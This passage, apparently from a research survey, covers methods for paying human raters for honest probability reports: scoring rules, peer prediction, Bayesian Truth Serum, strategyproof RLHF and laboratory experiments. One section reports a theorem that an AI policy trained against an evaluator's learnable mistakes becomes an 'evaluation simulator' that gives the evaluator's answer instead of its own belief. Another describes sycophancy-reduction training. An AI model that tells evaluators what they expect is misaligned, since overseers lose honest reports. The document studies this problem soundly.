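Raters may also care about being rehired or promoted, and so about what an evaluator thinks of their ability. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert in this position, who sees private evidence and sends a message. The evaluator later learns the truth and compares it with the message to judge how good the expert's information is. The expert wants that judgement to be as favourable as possible, and so usually has a reason to misreport even though the answer key is correct.

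A case with two answers shows why. Suppose everyone starts out 80% sure of A, and the expert's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. The expert's confidence in A rises to 90% if the evidence points to A and falls to 63% if it points to B. The evaluator will think better of an expert whose evidence turns out to be right. Since A is more likely than B either way, an expert with evidence for B does best by claiming to have evidence for A. An evaluator who understands this learns nothing from the claim. With evidence this accurate, the expert can honestly reveal it only if the starting probability of A is between 30% and 70%.

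The expert's top answer is A in both cases, so only a designer who collects probabilities loses information. The lost information is the difference between 0.63 and 0.90, which was the reason for collecting probabilities.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence varies continuously, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. For example, an expert who is estimating a number and doesn't know their own ability is tempted to shade the estimate towards the value that they and the evaluator both expected beforehand, because an extreme claim is too likely to look as if it came from poor information. This is different from guessing a supervisor's private opinion, which the marker formula covers.

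*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that, in one version of the model, an expert can send at most two distinguishable messages in equilibrium, where the evaluator correctly anticipates the expert's behaviour. The expert can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. On this account, if raters cared only about their reputation, a slider with a hundred positions would collect no more information than a choice between two answers. When experts speak in turn and hear each other, the shared view eventually becomes so firm that later experts add nothing, which is an argument against showing raters the earlier ratings.

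The theory doesn't always predict caution. According to *The strategy of professional forecasting*, another 2006 paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasts lean towards the prior expectation if the audience takes them at face value. If the audience allows for the forecasters' motives, the forecasts are imprecise but don't lean either way. Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, and an evaluator who expects honest reports will take an extreme one as a sign of ability. Payments could in principle offset these incentives, but the designer would have to know how much each misreport improves the expert's reputation. The laboratory experiments address whether people actually shade their reports towards an evaluator.

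### A policy that learns its evaluator

A policy in training also has a marker, and the policy receives far more feedback than any one rater does. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021. In the 2026 model, the system answers each question with a single value, and its honest answer is the one it considers most probable. An evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. This is the reward for the top answer, with the evaluator's guess as an answer key that may be wrong.

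An evaluator's mistake is "learnable" if, given what the system can observe, the answer most likely to be right differs from the answer the evaluator is most likely to give. The rater with a credence of 0.55 faces a learnable mistake, but the rater with a credence of 0.7 does not, although the marker has the same error rates for both. According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any system that always earns the highest expected reward will give the evaluator's answer on those questions, and so will be dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator.

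They add that unpredictable errors may leave the incentive for honesty intact. The marker who errs 20% of the time in both directions is an example, since these errors never change which answer is most likely to be marked correct. This works because the system names only one answer. With a proper score on the whole distribution, the same marker would move the best report from 0.7 to 0.62. Rewarding the distribution therefore makes the policy's report sensitive to errors that would not matter if only the top answer were rewarded.

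The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Suppose engineers label snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and the snippets are simple enough that every label is right. A system that predicts whether the code works and a system that predicts what the engineers will say earn identical rewards. Their predictions differ later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineers to find. The rewards don't favour the honest system, so training may produce either.

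This theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally on the training questions over the others. Real training methods may well favour one kind of system, and the theorem doesn't identify which. The result about learnable mistakes assumes that the system performs optimally however circumstances change, and that its answers affect only its reward. The whole model assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

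A correct answer key and a proper scoring rule would solve only part of the problem. They make honesty the best choice for someone who is rewarded according to the score, but developers want the policy to stay honest in use, when nobody is scoring it.

### What a designer can change

The simplest remedy is to hide who the marker is. Suppose a platform has two markers. The lenient one says A 95% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The strict one says A 65% of the time when A is right and never when it is wrong. A rater with a credence of 0.7 in A should report 0.725 to the lenient marker and 0.455 to the strict one. If the platform picks the marker at random and keeps the choice secret, the rates average 80% and 10%, and the best report is 0.59 again.

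So concealment does not make honest reporting the best strategy, but it does make the distortion the same on every question, which helps the designer correct for it. It can't hide a leaning that all the markers share, for instance because they follow the same written guidelines. Raters who see their scores will also gradually work out the marker's habits. Concealment looks close to hopeless when training a policy, because every reward carries some information about the judge model.

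Using several markers reduces the errors themselves. If three markers with rates of 0.8 and 0.1 vote independently, the majority says A about 90% of the time when A is right and 3% when it is wrong. The best report for a credence of 0.7 rises from 0.59 to 0.64, and with nine markers it reaches 0.69. Three markers are enough to stop the rater with a credence of 0.55 from naming B, but only just, because the chance of an A verdict is 0.505.

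All of this assumes that markers don't tend to make the same mistakes. If A is right but each marker has a 40% chance of seeing it, a majority of nine markers will choose A only 27% of the time. On such questions, a bigger panel gives raters a stronger reason to repeat the common mistake. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy errors from systematic ones. Extra markers average out the noisy errors but leave the systematic ones, the kind that raters and policies can learn.

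If a real outcome eventually settles the question, the designer can wait for it and doesn't need a marker. This works for forecasts and for code that developers can run. But no later event will show which of two jokes was funnier, and many outcomes only approximate the truth. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a proper rule scored on those tests elicits the probability that the code passes, not the probability that it is correct. Even with a real outcome, the designer needs a fixed scoring rule, because the reputational models show that the outcome isn't enough if an evaluator turns it into a general impression of the rater's ability.

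Outcomes may be known for only some questions, and the reports can affect which ones. If a platform blocks every reply that raters call dangerous, nobody finds out whether those replies would have done harm. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) shows that applying a proper scoring rule to only some agents does not ensure truthful reporting in the setting it studies. For example, suppose a platform checks only reports above 0.6 and pays a flat 0.6 for the rest. A rater with a credence of 0.65 expects 0.545 from an honest report under the quadratic rule, so the rater does better by reporting 0.6 and taking the flat payment. Randomly choosing which questions to check, regardless of the reports, avoids this problem. Fining raters who fail a check is not an adequate substitute when the checks are noisy, because an honest rater can fail one by bad luck.

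Finally, the form can have two boxes, one for the rater's own credence and one for the predicted verdict. The rater in the example writes 0.7 in the first and 0.59 in the second, and the platform scores only the prediction. The rater can earn the full expected bonus without disguising their own view. The gap between the two numbers also shows where raters expect the marker to go wrong.

But raters' pay doesn't depend on the credence they report as their own, so someone who writes 0.5 in that box without reading the question loses no money. Scoring the box by the marker's verdict would lead raters to report 0.59 again. The platform could instead score it on a random sample of questions with established answers, as long as raters can't tell which questions those are. Where no such answers exist, the platform would need a payment method that works without an answer key.

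## Paying raters when there is no answer key

Without an answer key, the simplest scheme compares raters with each other. Two people judge the same item separately, and both earn a bonus if their answers match. This rewards each rater for predicting what the other will say, even if the other is wrong.

Suppose raters check snippets of code for bugs, and each earns a $1 bonus for giving the same answer as another rater. A specialist finds a bug that she is certain about but expects only one in ten other raters to notice. She expects to earn 10 cents by reporting the bug and 90 cents by calling the code sound. Asking her for a probability doesn't help, because if a strictly proper rule scores her report against the other rater's answer, her best report is a 10% chance of a bug. Raters can also all earn the full bonus by answering "no bug" without reading the code.

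### Peer prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a different way to use the second rater. The platform uses the first rater's answer to forecast the second rater's answer, then pays the first rater according to a strictly proper score for that forecast.

To do the conversion, the platform must know how common bugs are and how often raters make mistakes. Suppose 20% of snippets have a bug, and a careful rater sees a bug in 60% of the buggy snippets and 10% of the sound ones. A rater who sees a bug should be 60% sure it is real, and should expect a second rater to report it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. For a rater who sees nothing, that probability is 0.15. The platform therefore converts "bug" into a forecast of 40% and "no bug" into a forecast of 15%.

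If the platform paid raters simply for agreeing, a rater who had seen a bug would expect a payment of 0.4 for reporting "bug" and 0.6 for reporting "no bug". Under peer prediction with the quadratic rule, the same rater expects 0.52 for "bug" and about 0.40 for "no bug", so the honest report earns more.

This holds only if the other raters are honest too. If everyone says "no bug" without looking, each earns about 0.96, while honest raters earn 0.70 on average. Nobody can gain by being the only one to change, so blind reporting is an equilibrium, just as honesty is. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh cite a general result that, in the original peer prediction scheme with two answers, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than honesty. A designer can choose payments that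 remove these equilibria, but only if the designer knows all the probabilities and raters don't randomise their answers.

### Using several items to detect blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh solve the problem by comparing raters on more than one item. In their simplest scheme, a rater earns 1 point for matching a second rater on a snippet they both checked, and loses 1 point if their answer on another snippet matches the second rater's answer on a third. Matches between unrelated snippets show how often the two would agree without looking at them.

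If all raters always say "no bug", their answers match on both shared and unrelated snippets, so they earn nothing. Raters who flip coins also earn nothing on average. Honest raters in the example match 76% of the time on the same snippet and 68% of the time on unrelated snippets, so they earn an average of 0.08 points per snippet. A rater who has seen a bug expects "bug" to match with probability 0.4 on the shared snippet and 0.2 on an unrelated one, for an expected gain of 0.2. Saying "no bug" has an expected loss of 0.2, because it matches with probability 0.6 on the shared snippet and 0.8 on an unrelated one.

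Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. The theorem covers questions with two answers and raters who are right more than half the time when they try. The platform doesn't need to know how accurate each rater is, but it has to pay enough to make the effort worthwhile. If a rater values the effort of checking a snippet at 10 cents, a point must be worth at least $1.25. If only 1% of snippets had a bug, honest raters would earn about 0.005 points per snippet, and a point would have to be worth about $20. The average payment would still be 10 cents, but a rater could gain or lose $20 on a single comparison.

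Raters report honestly here when they report what they saw, which may differ from their top answer once they allow for how rare bugs are. When 1% of snippets have a bug, a rater who thinks they see one should still be 94% sure that the code is sound, because most sightings are false alarms. But the scheme makes "bug" the better answer, because the chance that the second rater also reports a bug has risen from 10.5% to 12.9%. A designer who wants the probability of a bug has to calculate it from the reports.

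The proof also assumes that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. But raters can see some features at a glance, and if they all base their answers on the same one, they can earn more than they would by working carefully. Suppose raters comparing two chatbot responses all pick the longer one, which is listed first half the time. Their answers always match on shared items and match half the time on unrelated ones, so each rater earns an average of 0.5 points per item. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time on evenly balanced questions average only 0.18.

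Neither method helps the specialist. She expects a 10% chance that a second rater will report her bug, which is closer to the 15% forecast for "no bug" than to the 40% forecast for "bug". In Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, she loses 0.1 points on average by reporting the bug. Both methods assume that a rater who sees something unusual will expect others to be more likely than usual to see it too.

### Bayesian Truth Serum

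The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004, can reward a minority answer. Each rater gives their own answer and predicts the vote distribution. The method then gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the raters predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score as the sum of two terms. For a rater who chose answer k, with equal weight on both terms, it is

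$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here x̄ is the actual share of votes for an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is this rater's own prediction. The first term, the information score, depends on the rater's answer. The second, the prediction score, is zero if the rater predicts the vote distribution exactly and negative otherwise.

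If 70% of raters say a snippet has no bug (answer A) and 30% say it has one (answer B), but everyone predicted an 80/20 split, then B is more common than predicted. Its information score is ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, while A's is ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The prediction score for an 80/20 forecast is −0.03, so raters who chose B get 0.38 in total and those who chose A, the majority, get −0.16. A rater who had predicted 95/5 would have a prediction score of −0.32 instead of −0.03.

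With these weights, the raters' scores on each item add up to zero, so a platform that wants raters to earn money overall has to add a fixed fee.

A rater can't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common, but their own observation gives them a clue. In the earlier example, a rater who has seen a bug expects 40% of the others to report one, while a rater who has seen nothing expects 15%. The first rater therefore has reason to think that the group is underestimating how many people will say "bug". In a large group of honest raters, both raters expect a higher information score if they answer honestly. The rater who saw a bug expects 0.28 for saying "bug" and −0.29 for saying "no bug", while the rater who saw nothing expects −0.37 for "bug" and 0.03 for "no bug".

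The specialist can now earn more by reporting the bug, even though she is in a minority, as long as the other raters expected even fewer people to report one. She still loses if they predict that a fifth of raters will report a bug, as they would for an ordinary snippet, and only a tenth do.

Several conditions have to hold before honesty is an equilibrium:

- The group must be large. How large depends on the raters' beliefs, which the platform doesn't know.
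- Raters must start from the same beliefs about how answers are likely to be distributed, though the platform doesn't have to know what those beliefs are.
- A rater's own observation must change what they expect others to say, and raters with different observations must end up with different expectations.
- Raters' observations must be independent of each other once the underlying distribution of answers is fixed.

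Raters earn nothing extra by agreeing blindly, since a group that unanimously says A and predicts unanimity scores zero. But a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw gets the same scores as a group of honest raters, because reversing every report only swaps the names of the answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh object that crowdsourcing platforms can rarely afford enough raters per item. A later variant, Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honesty an equilibrium in groups as small as three, but raters can earn the maximum payment by all giving the same answer.

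The serum also asks each rater to predict the distribution of votes, but not to report their own credences. A rater who is 60% sure there is a bug answers "bug" and predicts that 40% of raters will agree, but never reports the 60%. The scheme therefore suits a designer who wants top answers and an estimate of the vote distribution. To learn how sure each rater is, the designer would need to add another question, which the score wouldn't cover.

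### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the same score to train language models, to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to believe. For each true/false question, which came with a user's stated opinion, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The researchers scored each response using the answers and predictions of all 64, including its own, without using the correct answer. Training then made high-scoring responses more likely.

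The study had 1,000 questions, with 100 kept for the final test. The model answered each test question both with and without the user's opinion. The main model, with three billion parameters, changed its answer on 23% of the questions before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy with the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without the opinion fell by two points.

The researchers then trained the model with parts of the reward removed. With only the information score, the model almost always gave the same answer, and its accuracy under pressure fell by 29 points. The theory predicts this kind of failure. If a block of responses repeats the user's opinion and the predictions still underestimate how common that opinion is, repeating it earns a reward. Only the prediction score corrects those predictions, and it had been removed.

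Training on the prediction score alone reduced changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. This is stranger, because the prediction score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer only two untested guesses about the cause. One is that the prompt itself discouraged agreement by telling the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. The result makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the incentives that Prelec's theory describes.

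The other comparisons are also mixed. A simpler scheme, which gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer and collects no predictions, worked about as well as the full reward. Two versions of the robust variant, which has the stronger guarantee for small groups, did not improve results significantly. Three of the four other models on the same test did not change significantly. The fourth improved significantly with only one of the two prompts, and the researchers had picked its final version by hand. They ran each experiment once.

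The truth serum used roughly 80 times as much computation as ordinary training on labeled examples because the model has to write 64 responses for every training question. One method that used labeled examples, training the model on correct answers alongside invented user opinions, reduced changed answers to 1%. The truth serum is therefore attractive mainly where computation is plentiful and correct answers are scarce.

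The 64 respondents were samples from one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about paying people. The samples shared the same weights and prompt, and differed only through random sampling. They had no separate experience to draw on and no incentive to save effort. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the reward pushes the model towards the answer its own knowledge best supports, which preserves the mistake if the model is wrong.

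### Raters who want to steer the model

All these schemes assume that raters care about their pay. Some raters may care more about how the trained model behaves. A rater who wants it to favour their political views, for instance, can have a reason to misreport even without a bonus.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for raters who divide 100% between the possible answers. The percentages measure how much a rater likes each answer, not the rater's credence about a fact. The developer pools the raters' distributions into one and trains the model on preferences sampled from it.

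In their example, one rater favours the first of two answers by 0.6 to 0.4, and all the others favour the second by 0.8 to 0.2. The pooling rule takes the lowest probability that any rater gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If everyone is honest, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, and the pooled distribution is (1/3, 2/3). But if the first rater reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4). This is exactly what that rater wanted, however many others disagree. The false report keeps the rater's true top answer and only exaggerates its probability.

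This rule protects minorities unusually well, which makes it easy to exploit. Averaging is harder to exploit. With ten raters, the average for the first answer is 0.24 if everyone reports honestly, and the lone rater can raise it only to 0.28 by reporting certainty.

Park and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate by charging raters for their influence. The developer picks the pooled distribution with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each rater then pays for how much farther this distribution is, in total, from the other raters' reports than the one the developer would have picked without that rater. The idea comes from auctions in which bidders pay for the loss they impose on others.

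The averaging example shows how this works if distance means the squared difference in the number for the first answer. (Minimising the total squared distance produces the average.)

| Lone rater's report | Pooled result | Rater's own distance | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, honest | 0.24 | 0.130 | 0.014 | 0.144 |
| 1.0, exaggerated | 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the result closer to the rater's view, but it raises the charge by more than the rater gains. Apart from an amount the rater can't affect, their total loss is the distance from the result to their true view plus the distances from the result to the others' reports. The pooling rule minimises this sum if the rater is honest, so no false report can reduce their loss, whatever the others report.

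The charge works only if the developer knows how much money the result is worth to each rater. Suppose the lone rater cares ten times as much about the pooled result as the formula assumes. Reporting 1.0 then reduces the total loss from about 1.31 to 1.08, so the rater exaggerates despite the charge. The most committed raters, who are the most likely to try to steer a model, are therefore the hardest to deter. Charging people who are doing work is also awkward. Park and colleagues suggest collecting the charge through taxes by a regulator or deductions from pay. Their main experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, compare ways of learning reward models and do not test the charge.

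### Steering through single choices

Raters can also steer a model even if the form allows only one answer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who choose the better response in each of many pairs. The developer infers from these choices how much each rater values various features of a response, and trains the model to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

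One of their examples has two raters and two features, say accuracy and politeness. The first rater values only accuracy and the second only politeness. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, a has a total value of 1 and b has 0.75, so the model learns to give a. If the first rater instead chooses as if they disliked politeness as much as they liked accuracy, the apparent value of a drops to 0.5 while b stays at 0.75. The model then learns to give b, which the first rater prefers.

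Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two published methods for combining diverse preferences can be manipulated in this way. They construct a worst case in which one strategic rater makes the model almost worthless to the group.

They also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which states that if there are at least three possible winners, the only deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate is to let one person decide. Real datasets may not suffer this much, and the result doesn't cover schemes with payments, such as Park and colleagues' charge.

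Under further assumptions, a method based on medians does better. If five raters give politeness weights of −1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.12 and the median is 0.3. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 100, the average rises to 20 but the median stays at 0.3. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. A rater may still gain a little by misreporting, but the upper bound on this gain shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the trained model approaches the best one. The main assumption is that the model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful if, for example, making responses more thorough also makes them longer.

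### Whether probability reports give a manipulator more room

Neither group compares the two kinds of form directly, but their examples suggest that the answer depends on how the developer combines the reports.

If the developer averages the raters' reports, one rater in ten can move the average by at most 0.1, whether they report probabilities or votes. But probability reports let raters who exaggerate gain influence over honest ones. Suppose one rater honestly gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3. The average is 0.45, but the first rater can raise it to 0.65 by reporting 1.0. With votes, the two would tie at 0.5, and the first rater could not exaggerate because a vote already counts at full strength.

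If the developer multiplies the probabilities, as in the geometric pooling that Park and colleagues also consider, one rater can have far more influence. A rater can veto an answer by giving it a probability of zero. With nine raters at 0.2 and one whose honest report is 0.6, geometric pooling gives the first answer 0.23. The lone rater can raise this to 0.6 by reporting a number extremely close to 1. A developer can limit this influence by restricting reports to between 1% and 99%, so that the rater can raise the result only to 0.31.

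Raters restricted to single choices can still fake a strong preference by choosing consistently over many pairs. But the rater in the politeness example has to pick some responses they like less to do this, and a developer might notice by including pairs where one response is clearly better, whereas the rater who reported 13/15 instead of 0.6 never has to name the wrong favourite. For questions of fact, a developer could detect such exaggeration by checking calibration over many items, but for matters of taste there is no outcome to check it against.

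## Laboratory experiments on people paid for stated probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives people the highest average payment when they report their credence honestly. But many people would accept a slightly lower average in return for less risk, so the quadratic rule gives them a reason to report a probability closer to one half than their credence.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a hidden urn is red, and the experimenter pays for the stated probability using a quadratic rule scaled to run from $0 to $8. An honest report earns $7.68 if the urn is red and $2.88 if it is blue, an average of $6.72. Reporting 0.7 earns $7.28 or $4.08, and reporting 0.5 earns $6 either way. Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore lowers the average by only 8 cents and raises the payment for a blue urn by $1.20. If the participant's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment,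 which is one simple way to model risk aversion, the best report is about 0.74.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui proposed a remedy in 2013, the binarized scoring rule. Participants can win a single prize, say $8, and their report affects only their chance of winning it. A participant who reports a probability of q for red wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. If their credence in red is 0.8, reporting it honestly gives them an overall 84% chance of winning, compared with 83% for a report of 0.7 and 75% for a report of 0.5. The participant receives either $8 or nothing, so no report can guarantee a payment in between. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning should therefore report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

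Experimenters can apply the rule without showing participants a formula. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the participant wins when the report is above the smaller number. If the urn is blue, the participant wins when the report is below the larger number.

Early tests favoured the new rule over the quadratic one. Hossain and Okui had each participant use both rules, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the results held when each participant used only one. But a rule can do better than the quadratic one and still produce many dishonest reports, which researchers can count only if they know what an honest report would be.

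### Known probabilities and visible payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, solved this problem by telling participants the right answer. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that the computer would choose a red urn, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then reported how likely red was, for a chance at an $8 prize under the binarized rule. An honest participant who understood the task only had to repeat the number they were given. Danz and colleagues counted any other report as false.

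All participants read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The four groups, of about 60 people each, faced the same payments but differed in what else they learned. In the full-information group, the screen showed the chances of winning with each possible report, and participants saw after each round what chance they had earned. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group got only the verbal description of the two random numbers, and a fourth got no details.

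| What participants knew about the payments | False reports, all rounds | When the probability was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |

People who could see exactly how the rule rewarded honesty were about twice as likely to misreport as people who had to trust that it did. In the group that saw the details, 15% were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the group that did not. The extra false reports were mostly shifted towards 50%. When the true probability was not 50%, 28% of reports in the group that saw the details were shifted from it towards 50%, compared with 6% in the other group.

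The false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average in the full-information group, and by similar amounts in the others. Across all reports, including honest ones, the average error was about 7 points with full information and 3 or 4 without details. Errors of this size are tolerable for some uses, but they lean in one direction, so averaging more reports will not remove them.

A fifth group started without details and, after each round, saw only the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

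Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause. The binarized rule should remove its effect, and participants' choices in a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped, so part of the problem was that participants found it hard to combine two chances. Some also seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up. One explained that a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize in either case. Under the rule, a participant who is 99% sure of the red urn but reports 89% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and lowers it by only about one point if it is red.

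To test the payments by themselves, Danz and colleagues showed 162 people the 11 pairs of winning chances that the rule offers, without mentioning beliefs or honesty. When red had a 20% chance of counting, half of the participants chose a pair with more even chances than the best one, and a fifth chose a more lopsided pair. When the chance was 30%, the shares were 38% and 19%. In both cases, most people didn't choose the pair that everyone should prefer in theory. They had no hint about which pair was best, so the result is evidence about their own preferences and arithmetic. Raters might choose better if a platform told them that honest reports earn more.

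The quadratic rule did no better. In an online version with 60 people per group, Danz and colleagues report that 39.2% of reports were false when participants were given details of the payments, and 25.6% when they were not. They again found no link to risk attitudes.

### Beliefs that nobody handed out

Repeating a stated probability is a strange task, and raters aren't shown the probabilities they report. In the same sessions, participants also saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their reports. Few people do this calculation correctly, so a wrong report may still be honest. But when the correct probability was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, 12% of the full-information group's reports were exactly 50%, compared with 3% in the group without details.

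Danz and colleagues then repeated a 2007 study in which Niederle and Vesterlund asked people to rank themselves against three others at adding numbers. The original study paid participants $1 for guessing their rank correctly, a reward for the top answer, and found that men were more confident than women. In the new version, participants gave a probability for each rank under the binarized rule. When participants were not given details of the payments, men's stated chance of coming first was 15 percentage points higher than that of women with similar performance. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

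A researcher who had run only the second version would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident. But the samples were small (74 and 68 people), and given the standard errors, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The experiment with known probabilities is much stronger evidence that payment details distort reports.

Danz and colleagues' advice supports rewarding the top answer when a study can use less precise beliefs. They suggest asking people which event they consider most likely and paying them only if it occurs. They also suggest asking whether a belief lies above a cutoff that matters for the decision. Such payments are easier to explain and leave less room for hedging, but a single pick does not show how confident the person was.

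Two attempts to check the result appeared in 2025. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their work makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, ran a new experiment that October. People predicted outcomes of the UK National Lottery with or without details of the binarized rule. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight, too few to confirm or overturn the finding. The study's registry entry, last updated in November 2025, lists no results.

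### Paying for accuracy or paying a flat fee

The Pittsburgh experiments compare people who are offered the same payments but know different amounts about them. A platform may first want to know whether to pay for accuracy at all.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, recruited 470 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About a third received a flat 20 cents for each belief they reported. Another third were paid under the binarized rule. The rest were paid under a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which in effect finds how high a lottery's known odds must be for a person to swap a bet on the event for it. Bonuses under the two incentive schemes averaged 27 and 24 cents per belief.

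For dice rolls and other events with known probabilities, the three groups were equally accurate on average. The incentive schemes improved accuracy only among less educated participants. The schemes took longer to explain, and people found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method the hardest to understand. Participants who were more attentive and better with numbers gave better reports under every form of payment.

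The results differed for harder questions, in which participants judged whether political and historical statements were true and estimated how well other people would do on the same statements. The flat-fee group answered exactly 50% most often, and the binarized group did so least often. When the binarized group gave an answer other than 50%, it was also more likely to be on the correct side of 50%.

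This can be reconciled with the Pittsburgh result, where telling people the details of the same rule led to more answers of 50%, because people can give that answer for different reasons. Someone who already knows the probability may answer 50% for safety, while someone on a flat fee may choose it to avoid thinking. Burdea and Woon suggest that incentives help mainly by getting people to work out a belief at all. This would explain why the rule helped on unfamiliar questions and did little for dice rolls. Rating chatbot answers is usually more like the unfamiliar questions.

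*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, later compared the same two incentive methods with unpaid reports and found that the incentive methods took significantly more mental effort. Their theoretical benefits did not always produce better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the researchers' centre's blog. The study used events with known probabilities, where incentives have the least thinking to encourage, so it provides little evidence about difficult judgements.

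### Experts judged by an evaluator

In all these experiments, payment depended on a fact. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, instead paid people according to an evaluator's opinion of them, to test the theory that experts shade their reports to look well informed.

The experiment used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core. Half of the time, the computer drew the ball from an urn in which the shell and core always matched. Otherwise it drew from an urn in which their colours were unrelated. A participant acting as reporter saw the shell and sent a message, "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the message and the core, and stated the probability that the ball came from the matching urn. The reporter earned that probability in euros, so if the evaluator said 60%, the reporter earned 60 cents.

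Blue cores were more common, which tempted reporters to hide orange shells, though a reporter who saw a blue shell had to say so. When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell still meant the core was twice as likely to be orange as blue, and reporters did better by being honest if the evaluator trusted them. When 80% were blue, a core with an orange shell still had a 57% chance of being blue, and theory predicts that reporters will say "blue".

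The main experiment had 94 participants, who played 64 rounds and changed partners after each. In the later rounds, reporters planned to be honest about an orange shell 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were. The drop fits the theory, but the high rate of misreporting in the 60% condition is surprising. Reporters who misreported there gave up their top answer as well as some of their evidence, and honesty would have earned them about 2 cents more per round, given how evaluators actually behaved. In the 80% condition, misreporting earned about 10 cents more per round than honesty.

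About 41% of reporters hid orange shells most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest in both. Only 15% switched as the theory predicts. No group of reporters earned money for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show how much of the misreporting was due to confusion. Reporters also had only two messages to choose from, so it cannot show how far people would move a probability on a slider.

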